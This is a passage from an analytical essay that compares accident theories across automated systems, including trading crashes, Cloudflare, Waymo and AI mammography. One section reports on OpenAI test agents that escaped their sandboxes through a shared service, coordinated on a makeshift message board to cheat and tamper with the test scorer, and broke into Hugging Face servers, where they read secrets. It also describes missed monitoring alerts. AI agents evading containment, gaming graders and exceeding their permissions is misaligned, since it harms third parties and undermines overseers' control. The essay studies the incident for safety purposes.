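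Ding blames the touch-screen controls, which crews disliked and which the navy had developed without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, partly agreed. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, lists the steering system's backup mode, which allowed the accidental transfer, as a contributing factor. But it gives the probable cause as poor navy oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. This finding is closer to the high-reliability explanation. Still, the captain had started using the backup mode regularly partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions, which supports Ding's view.

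The Kabul airlift is Ding's example of good development. In August 2021 the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own development unit, Kessel Run, had built in short cycles with regular feedback from users. The software could not handle the number of flights and began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several fixes with help from users. The military directed 2,627 flights during the mission, and more than 120,000 people left Kabul.

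Perrow's theory could also explain the airlift's success, so the success does not show that the development method prevents accidents. The airlift left more room for error than the other cases. Ding acknowledges that a software failure could have sent a plane to the wrong place without fuel support, which is a less immediate danger than a missile launch. The airlift was also much more loosely coupled, since it could continue while developers spent 12 hours on repairs, whereas a Patriot crew had one minute to decide.

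### The known fault at Dhahran

Ding opens with an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. A Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error in the system's clock caused the failure. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the fault and had a fix. Ding also argues that better army culture could not have prevented it.

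GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that the rounding error grew the longer the computer ran. After eight hours, the error shifted the radar's search area by 20 percent. After about 20 hours, the shift would reach 50 percent and the system would lose its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

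| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The army's Patriot office receives Israeli data that reveal the fault |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" but gives no number of hours |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

There was a gap between developers and users, since the designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. But GAO's dates make Ding's second claim doubtful. The Patriot project office corrected the software in five days, and officials attributed the later delay to wartime transport. A warning to restart the system every eight hours would probably have saved the soldiers. American commanders had also refused to attach data recorders because they feared this would shut the system down, while Israeli commanders used them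 and found the fault. An organization that looked harder for small failures could have found it sooner.

In Perrow's terms, Dhahran was a component failure accident, because one known error led to a foreseeable result. His theory does not cover such accidents, so Dhahran does not refute it. But someone who rated only complexity and coupling could miss the fault that killed 28 people.

### Ding's choice of cases

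Ding deliberately chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate normal accident theory or the importance of training. This made his test harder than if he had picked obvious failures of development. But he knew how each case had ended, and he did not examine waterfall projects that ran safely.

This matters because poor development was common. A separate GAO report found recurring problems with requirements and testing across American defence software. If nine in ten military systems came from a waterfall process and the process had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would still all involve waterfall software about 73 percent of the time. Ding's cases are also all American, which he attributes to his access to records and interviewees. His histories show how late feedback can contribute to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk.

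### Whether Ding's causes and Perrow's exclude each other

The two sets of causes often overlap. Ding himself says that the development process can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system. For example, the admiral responsible for the navy's ship programmes called the *McCain*'s helm controls "overly complex", according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Sailors' advice could have made them simpler.

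Some of Ding's evidence illustrates indirect information, one of Perrow's eight attributes of complexity. Operators on the *Vincennes* had to work out from separate readings whether an aircraft was climbing. Ding's account of how the system came to have this attribute complements Perrow's explanation of why it was dangerous.

The Dhahran failure suggests that late feedback can do harm even when it doesn't make a system more complex or tightly coupled, because the clock error would have been just as dangerous in a simpler system. An inspector who measures complexity and coupling accurately may therefore still need to study how the system was developed.

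### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues broaden Leveson's approach and apply it to AI. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and look for the same warning signs in the AI industry.

| Lesson | Past example | Warning sign in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | Knowledge of the *Challenger*'s weakness in cold weather did not stop the launch | Developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
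| Incentives favour speed and profit | Boeing played down a new system on its 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot stop a release |
| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders pressed for faster reactor building before Chernobyl | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying result | Managers sideline research on harm |
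| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Parts interacted dangerously at Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to users | A safety driver faced charges after an Uber test car killed someone | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Like Ding's examples, these come from disasters, which is a weakness because many companies rush their staff and never have a catastrophe. The causes of a single disaster are also open to dispute. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to show that parts can interact dangerously without any of them failing, whereas Perrow attributed the accident to large, avoidable mistakes.

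Their advice is most useful where it distinguishes giving critics real power from following a procedure. Many companies could appoint an official critic, but experiments with teams have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the role as an exercise. To be effective, critics need information, protection and influence over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues offer the "error budget" at large internet companies as a working example. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds the limit, they delay new features. An AI company could similarly agree to halt releases once its agents had taken a certain number of unauthorized actions. However, downtime costs the company money, while an agent's mistakes may mainly hurt others. Kroll and colleagues think regulation has to put pressure on companies in such cases.

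They also have doubts about applying Leveson's method to AI. Engineers specify what a conventional program should do, but a trained model learns much of its behaviour from examples, so analysts have less to check it against. A detailed analysis may also persuade managers that a system is safe when the analysis omits something important.

### What to inspect before a deployment

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that, after the San Francisco power cut, the engineer Philip Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Each explanation suggests asking for different evidence.

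| Explanation | What to inspect | Questions about a robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Hidden connections and time to recover | What do all the cars share? How long can one stand still before it blocks an ambulance? |
| High-reliability research | How staff handle mistakes and surprises | Do remote staff report odd stops? Can the most junior of them halt the fleet? |
| Leveson's systems approach | The control loop for each hazard | Who keeps emergency routes clear? Do replies arrive in time when every car asks at once? |
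| Ding's theory | How users influenced the design | Did firefighters and remote staff try early versions? What did developers change as a result? |
| Kroll and colleagues' lessons | Incentives and the power to object | Who can stop a launch? What happened to the last person who tried? |

What people had written about an accident's cause before it happened would help to distinguish the first four explanations. A regulator could collect a company's hazard analysis and users' complaints before launch, add staff reports during operation, and keep dated copies that nobody could alter. After an accident, investigators would search these records for the sequence of events that caused it.

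If Perrow is right, even skilled analysts who looked for the fatal combination should have missed it. Leveson's approach predicts that a good hazard analysis would include the unsafe action, though perhaps not all its possible causes. Ding's theory predicts a user complaint that came too late to change the design. The high-reliability explanation predicts warning signs that staff saw during operation but did not act on.

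The regulator would need the same records from deployments that had no accident. A warning in the files would count as evidence only if such warnings were more common before accidents than in deployments that ran safely.

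## Six automated and AI systems placed on the two scales

Six well-known cases can show how to rate real automation for complexity and coupling, but not whether these two properties predict accidents. Most are famous because something went wrong, and anyone who rates them today knows how they ended.

The ratings are low, medium or high. A system scores high on complexity if its parts have hidden or unplanned connections and nobody can directly see its overall state. It scores high on coupling if a fault usually does harm before people or safety devices can stop it. The ratings describe each system as it normally ran, including its buffers. Careful raters could differ by one level. The first two cases involve conventional trading programs, and the other four involve AI.

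### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market scores high on both tight coupling and interactive complexity. By 2010 many traders used programs that reacted to each other's orders, so every trade could set off more trades, and no trader knew how the other programs worked. Shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) had separate markets. But arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell in the other when prices differ, spread a price fall in one market to the other almost at once. Exchanges had some buffers, since they could pause trading automatically and cancel absurd trades afterwards.

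MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down on the day of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had used methods that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

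High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a slide presentation, lists only 16 of them among the 15,422 people and firms that traded the E-Mini that day. By 2:41 they were selling again, and because few others wanted to buy, they were soon trading mostly with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although other buyers were disappearing. The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

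The fund's program could not have caused the crash alone. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low point and the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, about two and a half times as fast. Prices still rose rapidly during those six minutes because buyers had returned. The crash was a system accident because the harm came from the combination of the program, the high-frequency traders and the shortage of buyers. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of adding to the pressure with large orders he planned to cancel. If they were right, his orders were also part of that combination.

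An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-Mini. Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that ran the futures exchange, told a US Senate committee that the price had dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second before the pause began. No person could have reacted in that time, and with more than 250 firms active on the exchange during that hour, staff could not have phoned them all to ask them to wait.

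Pauses at individual firms had the opposite effect. Many firms had programs that stopped trading after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, although over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were priced within 10 percent of their earlier value.

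Min and Borch (2022) interviewed 189 market participants and did fieldwork at a trading firm for *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*. They agree that automated markets are complex and tightly coupled, and suggest that trading firms adopt ideas from high-reliability organizations. Better habits could stop a firm from using such a crude selling program, but they would do less about many careful firms withdrawing together, which only someone with authority over the whole market can address. Leveson's approach therefore explains the crash better than high-reliability research does. Regulators later introduced the kind of control she recommends, a five-minute pause in any covered share whose price moves 10 percent within five minutes.

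*What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues that flash crashes are much less worrying than the 2008 financial crisis. It says markets have recovered from them within minutes because people know that faulty programs, not bad economic news, caused the fall. Markets did recover quickly, but this explanation fits 6 May poorly because some traders withdrew that afternoon fearing a disaster they had not yet heard about.

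### Knight Capital and the missed server

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. It scores medium on complexity because orders followed a fixed sequence but the program still contained old, unused code. It scores high on coupling because it could make more than a thousand trades a second and Knight had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

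The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to one of the router's eight servers. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers in stages. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests.

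Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. Its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July.

This was closer to a component failure accident than a system accident, because the sequence was short and an engineer could have discovered it by testing what happened if one server kept the old code. The SEC found that a written rule requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. There is still a case for calling it a system accident, since the missed server would have been harmless without the old code, the moved counter and the reused setting. The attempted repair was more like one of Perrow's surprises, because staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg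 on those as well.

Knight's loss suggests that tight coupling may be enough for an ordinary mistake to ruin a system's owner, even if the system is not highly complex. Speed is only one part of coupling, and the lack of an automatic stop mattered just as much. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. If the limit had halted trading automatically, the same fault at the same speed would probably have cost Knight very little.

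Knight instead relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and whose figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They eventually stopped the orders, and there was no repeat of the flash crash. Even so, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

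High-reliability research explains this accident at least as well as Perrow does. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The previous October, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after trading on leftover test data. It had fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

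### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for many websites and blocks attacks on them. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model needs a file listing the traits, called features, that it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because people who run malicious programs change their methods quickly.

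This fast distribution made the system tightly coupled. It was also highly complex, because the filter ran inside core software that many other services depended on, including the one customers' staff used to log in to their own applications.

Cloudflare (2025) explained that the outage of 18 November began with a security improvement. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access rules of a database, and the query that built the feature file started returning duplicate entries. The filter normally used about 60 features, and programmers had set a limit of 200 to reserve memory for them. The new file exceeded the limit, the software that read it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

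The engineers were updating the database in stages, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on entirely separate equipment, also went down by coincidence. These symptoms misled the engineers into suspecting a large attack. An automatic test had detected a problem at 11:31, but they did not focus on restoring an earlier file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the control panel that customers use, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

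This was a system accident. The new access rules worked, the query ran as written, and the memory limit was far above normal use, but together they disabled services that had nothing to do with detecting bots. The model's accuracy did not contribute to the failure. On an older version of the software, requests got through but each received a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many people.

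Engineers ended the outage by stopping the distribution of new files and restoring an old one. Leveson's approach explains the accident as well as Perrow's does, because it is easy to state the missing constraint that no new file should be able to crash the whole network. Cloudflare promised to check files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that turn off a feature everywhere. It could also test each new file on a small part of the network for five minutes. This would delay updates to its bot defences by five minutes, whereas the main part of the outage lasted about three hours.

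### Waymo's cars one at a time and all together

A single Waymo taxi and the whole fleet are different systems. A car in traffic is tightly coupled because a braking mistake can hurt someone within a second, but its mistakes rarely affect a car on another street. The fleet's cars share software and remote staff, which are common-mode connections. The fleet scores medium on complexity because a shared fault can appear in many cars at once and combine with local traffic. It also scores medium on coupling because the company can usually tell the cars to pull over, though a stopped car may block the road.

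Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This per-mile average is strong evidence of safety in everyday driving, but it is little help in judging the risk from rare faults that affect the whole fleet.

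The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was one such event. Mijares Torres reported that it affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point. The cars' requests for help overwhelmed the remote staff. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. The suspension kept the cars from adding to the congestion but left the city without the service.

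In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. According to Fortune, several cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Human drivers also miss closure signs, but cars running the same software are more likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

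If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure), they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, while Waymo's cars would have had about 194. By this rough calculation, a single shared fault would have to cause nearly 900 extra injury crashes to cancel the benefit. In an imaginary fleet of 4,000 cars, more than one in five would have to crash and injure someone before the company could stop the rest. A faulty update could conceivably do that, but parked and blocked cars are a much more likely result.

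The power-cut stoppage was closer to a component failure accident than a system accident. One shared resource, the remote staff, ran short, and a simple estimate of how many help requests a citywide blackout would produce could have revealed the problem. It was harder to foresee how some stopped cars would trap others. Leveson's control loop explains the stoppage at least as well as Perrow's theory, because the instructions the cars needed arrived too late.

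### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Breast cancer screening shows that a use of AI can have high stakes without being tightly coupled. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. For the other half, software first rated the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays, and two read the high-risk ones.

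This arrangement scores low on both tight coupling and interactive complexity. A mistake about one woman's images does not change anyone else's result. If the software marks healthy tissue, a radiologist can overrule it, and a woman who is called back has more tests before any treatment. A missed cancer can be fatal, but it usually develops over months or years, and the woman may notice symptoms or return for another screening in the meantime.

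The software is still a common-mode connection. If an update made it overlook one kind of tumour, the same error could affect thousands of women, many of whom would have only one radiologist to catch it. Clinics could limit this danger by having a second reader check a sample of low-risk images and by watching for sudden changes in the number of cancers found.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. The cancer news site ecancer (2026) reported that AI had also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent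 in interim results.

There was no accident to classify. A supporter of the high-reliability explanation could credit the radiologists' training and the screening programme's long experience, which may well explain why screening was safe to begin with. Those factors cannot explain the extra cancers found, because the trial randomly assigned women to the two groups within the same programme. The trial supports using AI in this setting, but an average over tens of thousands of women might not reveal a rare fault in the shared software.

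### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. The tests measured how well agents could find and exploit software flaws, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses for its customers.

The tests score high on complexity because the agents, unlike valves in a chemical plant, could create connections that their designers had left out. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate. But the sandboxes all had access to one service that supplied software packages, which was a common-mode connection, and the agents were skilled at finding unintended uses for software.

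Coupling was medium. OpenAI had plenty of slack because it could have paused the tests at any time without harming anyone. But the agents worked much faster than the people responsible for them, and once an agent had copied a password, nobody could undo the exposure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned the shared service into a message board, exchanged discoveries and gained access to the internet. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior, and Greenblatt (2026) summarized their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Over about a week, some 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked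 so that they could trick or tamper with it.

Much of this effort was based on a mistake. Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They had read about a public version of the test that checked for cheating, but OpenAI's version did not. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

Agents also passed on bad judgements, much as the teams in Xie and colleagues' experiments passed on false claims. One agent hesitated because it thought it lacked permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but there were not enough of them to stop the rest.

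Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

This was a system accident, and the clearest example of unplanned interaction among the six. The agents, the shared service and flaws at two companies combined in a way that OpenAI had not foreseen when it designed the tests. It happened before the main model was deployed, so counting deployments would have given no warning.

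This was less surprising by July, however. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July agents overloaded the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The people leading the repair did not know how the agents had been using it. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had made a new board.

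Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring, which used AI to pick out important warnings. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and linked its agents to the break-in the next day.

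High-reliability research explains better than Perrow's theory why the incident went as far as it did. OpenAI had weeks to pause the tests, but the staff who saw the early signs either did not recognize their importance or did not get them to the right people. OpenAI had not run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August, after improvements made with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood did not examine the company's safeguards, so they have not confirmed this estimate.

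OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles the rule on aircraft carriers that any sailor may stop flights. OpenAI's policy suits tests especially well because pausing a test causes little disruption. But 30 minutes may be too long for agents that can do serious damage sooner, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

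### The six ratings side by side

The ratings broadly fit Perrow's theory. The three system accidents happened in the three systems that scored high on complexity, and the system that scored low on both scales had no accident. But the ratings were made with hindsight, which can easily produce such a fit.

How long each fault lasted depended less on the coupling score than on whether someone had prepared a way to stop it. An automatic pause ended the E-Mini's fall within minutes. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop its fault, Cloudflare's engineers took about three hours to restore most traffic, and OpenAI's agents continued for days.

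None of these accidents was a catastrophe in Perrow's sense. The two systems that scored high on both properties could lose money or disrupt websites, but neither could release toxic gas. The numbers in the table are not comparable because they are counts of different things, such as traders, servers and women at screening clinics.

| System | Complexity | Coupling | Number in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
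| US stock market, 2010 | High | High | 15,422 traders in the E-Mini, 16 of them high-frequency | System accident: prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes |
| Knight Capital's order router, 2012 | Medium | High | 8 servers, one with the wrong code | Component failure accident: a loss of more than $460 million |
| Cloudflare's bot filter, 2025 | High | High | One feature file, sent to the whole network | System accident: about three hours of widespread website errors |
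| Waymo's fleet, 2025–26 | Medium | Medium | More than half a million rides a week in late 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers; a component failure accident in the power cut |
| Mammography with AI, Sweden | Low | Low | About 53,000 women screened with AI | No accident: more cancers found, with no more false alarms |
| OpenAI's agent tests, 2026 | High | Medium | About 1,200 agents on the message board | System accident: break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI |

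## System structure against number of deployments

A simple formula helps to show when a system's structure is the better guide to catastrophe and when the number of deployments is. Sort all deployments into classes with a similar structure and hazard. In each class, *N* is the number of deployments, *f* is the number of initiating failures each one has in a year, and *q* is the chance that such a failure becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year, *C*, is the sum over all the classes:

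*C* = *N*₁*f*₁*q*₁ + *N*₂*f*₂*q*₂ + …

An initiating failure is any mistake that gets out of the AI component, such as a wrong figure that another program reads. Perrow's theory is mainly about *q*, which should rise with interactive complexity and tight coupling. Leveson and colleagues insist that the hazard also has to be present. If a system cannot cause large-scale harm, *q* is zero however complex the system is.

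### A million deployments against fifty

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Loosely coupled, linear | Tightly coupled, complex |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Failures per deployment per year (*f*) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe (*q*) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures per year | 10 million | 500 |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.001 | 0.05 |

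The million deployments cause a catastrophe about once every 1,000 years, and the fifty cause one about once every 20 years. The fifty have far fewer failures but account for 98 percent of the expected catastrophes. Adding one more deployment like the fifty adds 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, as many as the million deployments cause together.

Each new deployment adds *f* × *q* to the total, whatever the value of *N*, unless it changes the risk of the others. A regulator deciding on one application therefore mainly needs to know about structure and hazard. A government estimating the risk to the whole country also needs to know the number of deployments. An increase from fifty to a hundred would cut the expected time between catastrophes from 20 years to 10. The strong claim that counting deployments adds nothing is therefore wrong, even when structure matters enormously.

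More deployments can also raise *f* and *q*. Bianchi and colleagues argue that as AI becomes easier to obtain, more groups have to run risky technology dependably, and fewer of them are likely to manage it. The first fifty companies to use AI in chemical plants may have better engineers than the next five hundred. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time, so *f* can rise without any new deployments.

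### How large the gap in *q* has to be

The tightly coupled class contributes more than the loosely coupled one only if its *q* exceeds the loose class's by a larger factor than the loose class's yearly failures exceed its own. In the example, the loose class has 20,000 times as many failures, so a failure in the tight class has to be more than 20,000 times as likely to become a catastrophe as one in the loose class. The next table keeps *q* for the tight class at 1 in 10,000 and varies it for the loose class.

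| *q* in the loose class | Ratio of the two *q* values | Catastrophes per year, loose class | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Tight class, by 50 times |
| 1 in 200 million | 20,000 | 0.05 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | Loose class, by 20 times |

In the bottom row, structure still makes each failure a thousand times more dangerous, yet the number of deployments matters more.

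Gaps this large are possible because the miss rates of independent safeguards multiply. If each safeguard misses one failure in 100, two safeguards in a row give a *q* of 1 in 10,000, and five give 1 in 10 billion. Three extra safeguards therefore account for the whole millionfold gap in the first table. In the toy model of a cascade, losing a few minutes of reaction time can also turn small cascades into unlimited ones.

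But, as with backup safety pumps, the gap depends on the safeguards being independent. If one shared flaw defeats all five safeguards in one of every million failures, *q* for the loose class rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in a million. The million deployments would then cause about ten catastrophes a year. A very low estimate of *q* is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that nothing connects the safeguards.

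Nobody has measured *q* for AI deployments of either kind. Wolf's refinery studies linked structure to how often releases happened, not to the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe. Waiting for a good safety record would also take too long. To be 95 percent confident that *q* is below 1 in *N*, we need about 3*N* failures without a catastrophe. For 1 in 200 million, that is 600 million failures, which would take 60 years at the loose class's rate. For 1 in 10 billion, it would take 3,000 years at the same rate.

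For now, the case for putting structure first depends on judging that the gap in *q* is very large. Such a gap is easy to believe between a program that drafts letters and one that controls a chemical reactor, but much less certain between two uses that both touch critical systems, such as an agent that maintains a hospital's software and one that orders its drugs.

### How shared models turn number into coupling

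If many deployments share a model, they can fail at the same moment. This does not change the average number of failures, but it can change how much harm they do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of many predictions of AI catastrophe, give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Wiping every phone on the same day could leave people unable to pay, travel or call for help.

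The formula therefore needs a separate entry for each thing that many deployments share. For this entry, *N* is 1, *f* is how often a fault reaches all the copies together, and *q* is the chance that the combined failure is a catastrophe. Suppose a shared model has such a fault once in ten years, and one in 100 of these faults becomes a catastrophe. The model then adds 0.001 catastrophes a year, as many as all the separate failures of the million deployments in the first example. Perrow would call the model a common-mode connection. It connects more parts of society as more people use it, so breadth of use becomes a form of coupling.

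Each user may still have good reason to choose the same model as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone's errors coincide. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out of every job or loan, and warns against a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop.

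That dispute concerns fairness in decisions such as hiring, but the sceptics' caution also applies to accidents. A widely shared model may be better than the alternatives, in which case using it would lower *f* everywhere. In the example, halving *f* for the million deployments would prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year, which is less than the 0.001 that the shared fault adds. The shared model would reduce the total if its shared fault were rare enough to add less than 0.0005.

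### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using different models reduces this risk only if the models fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

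More recent tests suggest that changing suppliers adds little independence among the best models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and weaker, openly available ones was only 0.07. A weaker model might therefore be a more independent check, although it will also make more mistakes.

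If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models like them could never raise the figure above about 2.6. Repeating the same model is even less useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between two runs of the same model, compared with 0.59 between different models. At a correlation of 0.91, thirty runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

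Majority votes are therefore disappointing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often chose a common wrong answer. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models as many votes as strong ones. In a test of programs written by twelve models, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Mixing different models still worked better than using one model repeatedly.

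Even an accurate average correlation between models' failures may not show how often every model fails together, which is the danger that matters most. For example, three models answering four questions could fail in either of two patterns. In the first, all three fail on one question, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. In the second, none fails on one question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both patterns, each model fails on half the questions, and the correlation between any two models' failures is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first pattern and on none in the second.

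*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured shared failures directly by testing 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. A designer who relied on those correlations would have been too confident in a backup model. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent. Any errors in the answer key would inflate the measured rate, because every model that solved the affected problem correctly would be marked wrong.

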